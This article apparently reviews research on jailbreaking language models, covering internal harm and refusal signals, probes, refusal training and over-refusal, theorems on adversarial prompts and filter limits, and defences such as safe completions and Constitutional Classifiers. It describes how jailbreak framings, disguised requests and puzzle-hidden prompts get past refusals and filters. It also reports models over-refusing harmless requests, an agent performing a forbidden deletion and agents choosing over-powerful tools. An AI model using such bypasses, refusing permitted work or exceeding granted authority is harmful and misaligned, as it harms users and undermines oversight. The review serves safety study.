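Under the persona framing, the model registered the harm but did not move towards refusal. When the request was rewritten, the model moved towards refusal but did not register the harm. The coding disguise left both the harm and refusal signals about as weak as for a harmless request. For the persona and rewritten requests, both signals were strong once the model was writing the harmful reply, which Chua and colleagues interpret as recognition that comes too late to change course.

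The rewriting result is puzzling because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. The model may have answered because the refusal direction captures only part of the decision, as Kwon's results suggest. The result also conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

Weng and colleagues tested the same rewriting method and reported nearly the reverse. In their three models, rewritten requests kept a fairly strong harm signal but produced only a weak refusal signal. The two groups used different measurements, so the disagreement may come from the measurements rather than the models. The claim that rewriting hides the harm but leaves the refusal signal active remains uncertain until someone applies both measurements to the same prompts.

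Chua and colleagues also plotted only framings that succeeded. If failed persona prompts show the same strong harm signal and suppressed refusal signal, that pattern can't explain why some prompts succeed and others fail.

### Predicting success from the prompt

Including failed attempts lets researchers test which internal features predict success. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 methods, and ran them on five open models. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the probes' data were successful.

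The probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two when tested on methods in their training data. When Kirch and colleagues left one method out of that data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was usually below 70% and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with less safety training, where the probes transferred better. The researchers conclude that different methods succeed through different features.

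The probes may have learned only to identify the method used. Success rates varied greatly between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median was 4% and the highest was 40%. A probe that only identified the method could therefore predict success fairly well for familiar methods, but would be of no use for a new one. Testing whether the probes can distinguish successes from failures of the same method would show how much more they had learned.

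Steering provides some evidence against that simpler reading. When Kirch and colleagues used the probes to adjust the models' activations, compliance rose or fell as the probes predicted. This worked on harmful requests with no framing, so at least some of the features affect compliance in general rather than just marking a particular method.

### Training both signals together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, also called HARC. For a harmful request, it adds the penalty

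$$
L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}})
$$

where p_harm and p_refusal measure how closely the activations align with the two directions and m is a target level. The penalty disappears only when both signals reach the target. For a harmless request, the method penalises either signal for being positive. It applies the same rules to the activations during the reply, so that the model can still refuse if the harm becomes apparent only then. It also trains the model on ordinary refusals and penalises changes to its replies to harmless requests.

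The table compares the original models with versions trained only on refusals and ordinary replies from the same collection, and with HARC.

| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, HARC | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, average of four framings | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Attack success rate, coding disguise | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
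| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC lowered the average attack success rate by more than three-quarters in both models. It also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, whereas ordinary training increased it. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Some of the benefit may come from HARC's penalty for changing replies to harmless requests, which the ordinary training did not include.

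The coding disguise remained the main weakness. HARC strengthens signals already present, and the disguise produced almost none. Ordinary refusal training made the models more vulnerable to the disguise. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, HARC lowered the disguise's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, and the rate for each of the other three framings to below 1%.

This comparison of four framings left out the persona framing from the earlier analysis. After training, persona prompts produced signals like those of plain harmful requests, but the main results don't include how often the model refused them. The researchers also did not test the method against attackers who know how it works, and they found that further training on harmful examples could undo it.

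### Do the patterns match the two explanations?

The persona pattern looks like a case of competing objectives, because the model detects the harm but something else in the prompt prevents a refusal. The coding disguise looks like a case of mismatched generalisation, because the model can follow the disguised request but barely detects that it is harmful.

Kwon's study provides the best internal evidence for competing objectives. When a harmful reply had already begun, the model relied on that beginning to continue it. When Kwon blocked attention to that beginning during the early part of the reply, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18% in the chat model and from 64% to 25% in the base model, which has had no safety training. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. Most of the tendency to continue a harmful reply therefore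 comes from ordinary text prediction, which fits the competing objectives explanation.

The match does not hold for languages with little training text. Mismatched generalisation was the better explanation there, but the internal signs of harm that Aziz and colleagues found fit the pattern that seemed to indicate competing objectives. Weng and colleagues' results suggest a reason. If refusal training mainly strengthens the step from recognising harm to refusing, that step can fail to generalise to a new kind of input even when recognition does.

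A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal therefore doesn't show why the refusal failed. In terms of the earlier equation, the reference model may have been unlikely to refuse under that framing, or refusal training may have added too little for that kind of prompt. The finished model's activations reflect both factors.

The coding disguise is also ambiguous, because it gives the model both a task to complete and an unfamiliar format. The rewriting pattern fits neither explanation well. If the harm signal is suppressed, the model may have misjudged the request, but that doesn't explain why it didn't refuse even though its refusal signal was active.

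The test proposed earlier, which compares a reference model with the final model under the same framing, could also help here if researchers measured not only the refusal rate but also both internal signals.

### Evidence of cause and the gap to commercial models

A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. Steering is a better test of what the model uses, but it can mislead too. Kwon replaced the activations at the start of a harmful reply with the average for harmful requests, and the model went back to refusing every time. Using the average for harmless requests instead had exactly the same effect, so the disruption itself had stopped the harmful reply.

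Adding only the harm direction restored refusal for 48% of the requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same strength. The harm signal therefore influences refusal, but part of the apparent effect came from disturbing the model.

Probes can also depend on the wording of the examples they are trained on. Kwon's harm probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from the collection used to train it, but 0.49 to those from another collection. A low score on an unusually framed request may therefore mean that the probe missed a harm signal present in the model.

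Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues and Chua and colleagues included models with about 70 billion, but Joad and colleagues don't claim that their findings extend to models of that size. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed commercial models. FAR.AI found that some of these models label plainly worded requests as harmful but answer them when they are reframed. This is consistent with separate signals for harm and refusal, but it doesn't show that the harm signal survives the reframing. The companies could measure activations in their own models, including on requests that their external filters would normally block.

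## Would more refusal training close the gaps?

More refusal training can close a gap that a developer knows about, but it often makes the model refuse harmless requests too. In one September 2026 experiment, training a model to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26% to 0.14%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on another test from 2% to 74%. Better training examples can prevent many of these unnecessary refusals, but they can't help when the request leaves out the fact that determines the right answer.

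### Training on known framings

A developer who learns of a new framing can collect examples of it, pair each with a refusal and add them to the training data. This worked for past-tense requests in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on role play probably explains why Claude v1.3 resisted that framing.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on Llama 2's chat model against a framing that begins the model's answer for it. In their training examples, the answer opened with a few words of agreement and then turned into a refusal. They mixed these with examples of harmless requests and helpful replies, using either about 22,000 general ones or 248 that closely matched the harmful requests.

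| Measure | Before | With general harmless examples | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, HEx-PHI | 62% | 3% | 6% |
| Attack success rate, SORRY-Bench | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Harmless requests refused, JailbreakBench | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench (hard set) | 5% | 99.9% | 55% |
| School maths problems refused | 0.2% | 51% | 1% |

With the general examples, the framing almost stopped working on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, but the model also refused half of a set of school maths problems. No company would sell such a model, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its usual size. The rates are also approximate, because a program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

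Training a model against one framing may leave it just as vulnerable to others, or more so. Chua and colleagues found that ordinary refusal training lowered the average success rate of the framings they tested but made their models more vulnerable to the coding disguise.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to harmless cues in harmful requests, which they call refusal triggers. For example, someone who wants a fake customer testimonial may ask for help creating a video in which actors endorse a product. If training pairs that request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusal with "create a video" or "can you help me" as well as with the deception.

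To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned requests before training. After training with refusals weighted at 20% and harmless examples at 80%, it refused 71%. The researchers then reworded the cleaned requests to resemble the originals less and less, and the refusal rate fell to 45% for the least similar versions. Those versions were also vaguer and left out details such as a filing cabinet, so the rate may have fallen partly because they sounded less suspicious.

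The matched examples in the table are based on these cleaned requests. They teach the model that the harmless cues alone are no reason to refuse, which would explain why 248 of them prevented more over-refusal than 22,000 general examples.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread in terms of the model's weights. Because all prompts share those weights, training that makes a refusal of prompt x more likely also changes the probability of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity:

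$$
\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x), \qquad K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}
$$

Here z(x) is the list of scores the model gives to each possible first token of its reply to x. The gradient ∇_θ z(x) measures how a small change in each weight would change those scores. K is large when the same weights control the replies to both prompts.

Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. K between harmful requests and lookalikes, measured on 25 prompts of each kind, was high from the start and hardly changed during training, so ordinary refusal training had not taught the models to treat the two differently.

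The same similarity lets refusals carry over to harmful requests that were not in the training data. A developer therefore has to change which prompts the model treats as alike, rather than simply stop refusals from spreading.

Lu and colleagues did this by adding a stage before refusal training that pushed apart the model's internal activations for harmful requests and for lookalikes. On OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, the share that Qwen2.5 7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. For Llama 3 8B, the share answered rose from 59% to 85%, while safe responses fell from 93% to 91%. K between the two kinds of prompt also fell, as expected from the explanation. Llama lost some ability, with its score on one science test falling from 56% to 51%.

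### Refusing within a topic

The experiment with political requests comes from *Safety for Whom?* by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026). They wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same elections. Training on refusal examples alone raised its refusal rate for harmful political requests from 9% to 85%. The same training also produced the 74% refusal rate on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

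The researchers then added harmless requests, each a close counterpart to a harmful one. They tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs in a separate comparison that used milder refusal training. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model therefore answered about 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much damage each kind of answer could do.

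Results from another training method also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. ThinkSafe, an earlier method, trained the same base model on a broader range of harmful requests. The resulting model had an average unsafe rate of 5.6% on the three general tests and refused only 1.2% of the XSTest requests. López-Ávila and colleagues report these figures for comparison but did not check that the two evaluations used identical prompts.

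### An audit of 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined whether models that refuse more harmless requests also answer fewer harmful ones, as would be expected if safety required over-refusal. They tested 21 models with published weights on four benchmarks: OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (hate speech and harmless statements about social groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia). A language model classified each of the 7.1 million replies as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

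The table gives the results for six models on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal but also includes some harmful requests. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, or practically zero.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
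| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent, but that conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the correlation in the OR-Bench results is about −0.4, which is consistent with a moderate trade-off but, with 20 models, could still be chance.

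The Qwen2.5 models are better evidence that the trade-off can improve, since they did well on both measures. But a model that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Qwen2.5 7B made far more errors of both kinds on the plainly worded JailbreakBench requests that Zhang and colleagues used.

Within a model family, the balance between refusing and answering was fairly stable across generations. The researchers think this balance depends more on a developer's training choices than on a model's size or design. They also found over-refusal linked to particular groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16% of those that mentioned Jewish people. This fits the idea of refusal triggers, because hate speech about a group shares many words with ordinary statements about it.

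The figures for harmful answers are less reliable than those for over-refusal. A second judge model almost exactly reproduced the over-refusal rates (correlation 0.99), but the correlation between the judges for harmful compliance was only 0.36. The audit's harmful prompts also had no jailbreak framings, so it can't show whether a model could become as resistant to those framings as Qwen2.5 is to plain harmful requests and still refuse no more harmless requests.

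### When the request does not contain the answer

Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same question about how people get into cinemas without paying. Ninety-five work for cinemas and five want to sneak in. If the model refuses, it turns away 95 people with a good reason to ask, and if it answers, it helps five people sneak in. Further training can change whether the model refuses or answers, but it can't produce the right reply for everyone, because both groups send the same words.

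In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same tools and vocabulary, so many of their requests look alike. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer systems. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained attack vocabulary as requests that did not, even though defenders wrote both.

The models also refused more often when a user said that the work was authorised. Participants may have mentioned authorisation mainly in their most suspicious-looking requests, which would explain some of the increase. Training against false appeals to authority may also have taught models to distrust true ones. A model usually can't check these claims, so if it learns to accept them, attackers will make them too.

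Which requests a model should refuse can also depend on the product. López-Ávila and colleagues give the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that are built on the same model but may need to refuse different requests on the same topic, so no single set of refusals is correct for both.

### Agents and the authority to act

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the problem is worse for agents, which delete records or send messages as well as writing text. In their view, the harm in a text lies in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. The harm in an action depends on what the user has allowed. If A is the authority that the user granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, the action is within bounds only if

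$$
\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A
$$

A command to delete an account looks the same whether or not the user has permitted it. Li and Zhao conclude that training a model's behaviour cannot make its actions safe, because the model's input doesn't include whether the user has permitted them.

One of their two testable claims is that safety training can leave an agent less safe than before. Their main evidence is an earlier experiment with instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A model trained to resist such attacks carried out a forbidden deletion in 78% of attempts, while the model without that training refused. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. These results, like those for the coding disguise, show that added training can do harm, but not that it usually does.

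The other claim, that no training on inputs and outputs can teach an agent to respect the limits of its authority, is too strong. A developer can state the limits in the input, for example that the agent may read files but not delete them, and then train the agent to obey those limits. The training experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* showed that refusal training can sometimes make actions safer, though it didn't directly test limits on authority.

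Li and Zhao also cite tests in which leading models, with no special safety training, chose tools with more power than the task needed. From start to finish, the models used only the minimum authority needed for fewer than 15% of requests. The paper attributes this partly to the powerful tools needing fewer details to operate. Training could change a preference for the easier tool, so this failure does not come only from missing information.

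The argument also requires a clearer division between text and action than exists, because how harmful a text is can depend on who asks for it, as with the cinema question. The argument from missing authority therefore applies to some chat requests, and fails for agents whose input states what they are allowed to do.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach the limits of training mathematically. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

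$$
P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}
$$

The source P₋ behaves badly, the source P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. A sentence more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the weight of P₋ in the model's next prediction, just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses.

The theorem requires α to be greater than zero. It also requires the two sources to remain distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence drawn from P₋ must add, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to the prompt. Finally, P₋ must behave badly whatever the prompt, with an average score that never rises above some negative number γ on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

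Under these conditions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small positive ε, and its length in sentences is

$$
n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)
$$

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1. The three logarithms are about 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, so n is about 8.8, and nine sentences are enough. The reason the number is so small is that the odds grow exponentially. If each sentence adds exactly 2 to the logarithm, the odds of the bad source after n sentences are

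$$
\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{2n}
$$

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 9 | 98.5% |

If more training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that α is one in a billion, the required length rises by only about 3.5 sentences. Sampling 1,000 replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds the same amount, according to another of the theorems.

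More training could even shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a Llama 2 chat model as in the base model, and they conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. For example, if α is one in 100 and β is 1, the two sources reach equal weight after 4.6 sentences. If training lowers α to one in a billion but raises β to 5, they reach it after 4.1.

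The researchers also tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Since nobody can separate a real model into two sources, they trained a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, as their estimates implied. The tests covered attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, rather than dangerous instructions.

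### Do the assumptions hold?

According to the paper's summary, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem is narrower. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a million can always behave badly, but no prompt can make it more likely to do so. The theorem does not apply because the model has no component that keeps behaving badly once it has started.

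This example is artificial because real models respond to their prompts, but a model that can recover from a bad start also breaks the assumption. Qi and colleagues' training made Llama 2 much better at recovering. If a model always had some chance of doing so, a longer prompt would not necessarily raise the risk towards certainty. Refusal training that changes how a model continues may therefore achieve more than the theorem suggests, while training that only lowers α leaves the model vulnerable.

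Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the model itself. A product can also screen prompts, check replies and suspend accounts. An input filter should catch a prompt made up of several openly harmful sentences.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it is to find a prompt that works. An attacker has no direct access to P₋ and must find a substitute or search by trial and error. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than 200 times as much for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5. All three models may be breakable in principle, but far fewer people will pay for the more expensive search.

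Limiting the length of prompts would help less. The formula gives a length that is enough for an attack, but a shorter prompt may also work. The example above needed only nine sentences. Conversations offer some protection, because a model's early refusals become part of the text it continues from and add weight to P₊. Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker can overcome this, but needs more text.

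Their guarantee also covers only the next sentence. A single insulting sentence may be all an attacker wants, but instructions for a weapon must be accurate over many sentences. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky prove that when someone can influence a model only through examples in its prompt, the number of mistakes it will make can be impossible to approximate. This makes safety harder to guarantee, but an attacker may also be unable to predict the model's mistakes, which makes an attack harder to rely on.

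### Limits on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some possible models, a filter can't catch all the failures that training leaves. Their proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

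This strengthens the case for safety-capability parity, the idea that a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model. A simple filter can normally block any prompt it can't decode, but here the disguised prompt looks like any other, so the filter would have to block ordinary prompts too. However, the proof doesn't show that any commercial model has this weakness. It relies on a model constructed to look for puzzles and solve them, and the researchers accept that this behaviour may be contrived.

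They prove a similar result for output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies when harm is difficult to recognise from the text, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. If a filter can easily recognise a harmful answer, as it often can with openly dangerous instructions, the result does not rule out blocking it. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore stronger than the theorems, which prove only that filters fail for some models and some kinds of harm.

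*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a safeguard that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it can't have all three of these properties: similar prompts lead to similar rewrites, safe prompts stay unchanged, and every result is safe.

Suppose every prompt has a danger score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The safeguard leaves prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt is barely unsafe. To prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near the threshold.

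They also prove a version for a finite set of prompts, which needs no assumption about smooth changes. In this version, a safeguard that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This does little harm if all the merged prompts are forbidden, since a provider may be willing to give them all the same refusal.

The theorems don't cover a filter that rejects prompts outright instead of rewriting them, as Anthropic's filter for Claude Fable 5 does.

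## What narrows the gaps besides more refusals?

Anthropic ran new filters on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, and the filters flagged about one request in 2,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers also attacked the filters for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Other methods change how a model handles doubtful requests, or try to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Each method addresses a different cause of failure, and most of the evidence for them comes from the companies that developed them.

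### Teaching the model the written policy

In ordinary refusal training, a model learns from examples of refusals and answers but never reads the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason refusals fail, since the model has to infer the rules and may get them wrong. Another reason is that the model has no time to think through a borderline request before responding. The paper's method addresses both problems by training a reasoning model on the text of the safety policy and on how to apply it.

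OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of the policy in front of each training request, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. Another model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model has access to the policy when it scores a reply.

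A written rule applies to a request in any form the model can interpret, so the method mainly addresses mismatched generalisation. In an example from OpenAI, a user encodes a forbidden request and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the added instructions as a trick, recalls the policy and refuses. The reasoning may therefore help with competing objectives too.

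OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 was better both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy text. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes similar measures of unsafe output and over-refusal.

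Later work gives a more mixed picture. In tests by Ri and colleagues, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B, which had similar training, refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) proposes making such models safer in use by tracing unsafe behaviour to the base model. This suggests that some pretraining habits survive this training.

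With this method, OpenAI doesn't need people to write or label the training answers, but the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, which takes time and computing power.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) illustrates this with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more threatening. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained differently, withheld the details even when the request was neutral and suggested safer sources of help, such as the manufacturer's specifications.

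The method behind GPT-5's reply, safe completion, judges the model's output instead of the user's intent. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the reply's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

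$$
r = h \cdot s
$$

Suppose a user asks how people get into cinemas without paying. The scores for three possible replies might look like this.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview, with advice for cinema staff | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

In this example, a bare refusal and dangerous instructions get nearly the same reward. The much higher reward for the third reply draws the model away from the instructions. This should reduce the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because the model can get a high reward for both at once. A refusal that includes an explanation and alternatives also gets a higher reward than a bare one.

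OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. Under the old version, the model refused all requests for advice on wrongdoing and any that closely resembled them. Under the new version, it should consider whether its reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific instructions. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even the overview.

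Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. The second comparison is more realistic, but it mixes the effect of the new method with every other improvement in GPT-5. For each comparison, three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy reviewed replies to requests about illegal behaviour, drawn from a set of 2,000.

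| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply was safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply was the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness was much larger than the gain in safety. The remaining failures also became less serious. In the controlled comparison, the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

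In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on one kind of request in a set of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users: openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. A model that tries to give part of an answer has more chances to include too much than one that declines.

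Safe completion is most useful when the request doesn't reveal who is asking. Of the 100 people who ask the cinema question, the 95 employees get most of what they need and the five others get little they can use. However, the method only works for information that can be given in more or less detail. Someone's home address has no safe part, so a model still has to give it or withhold it. The graders also scored each reply separately, so the results don't show how much a person could learn by collecting many partial answers.

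OpenAI still uses safe completions, which open the model safety chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The chapter also has separate tests for agents and for users under 18. Other researchers have kept a firmer line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more explanatory and constructive.

### Screening inputs and outputs

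An external filter can stop a harmful exchange even when the model fails to refuse. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" that defines what they should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives example rules for chemical weapons, which list acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless.

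A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each item on both lists. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known adversarial framings. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results, along with a large amount of ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's prompt. The other estimates after every token of the reply how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

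This design avoids several weaknesses of refusal training. A classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so a prompt can't easily exploit a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The varied training examples reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs. The output classifier also keeps checking a response after the first few words, when shallow alignment leaves a model exposed.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, no participant got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. That version also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power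 needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 2025 results therefore come from two different systems, one that people had attacked at length and one that was practical to use. Cunningham and colleagues tested both properties in a single successor system. They first replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the request. This classifier has more context but takes more compute, so they then added a lighter first check that sends it only suspicious exchanges.

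The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
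| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. If the older system added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as it did in the 2025 study, the production system would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but only with substantial effort.

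A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for some users. Most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology, so a filter could block many students and researchers in those fields without raising the average much. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, most of the prompts that Claude Opus 5's input filter blocked had been labelled harmless by outside sources.

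### Using the model's own activations

The production system needs little extra compute because its first check is a linear probe on the activations that Claude already computes while writing a reply. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, such a probe for an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

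Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Training on every position equally would teach the probe to be uncertain about that shared opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position t the weight

$$
w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}
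$$

where z_t is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word has little effect. A higher score means that the text looks more harmful. If the scores at three positions in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. Training then hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on a confident false alarm, which training penalises heavily.

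The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores:

$$
z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}
$$

On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe and the separate classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed.

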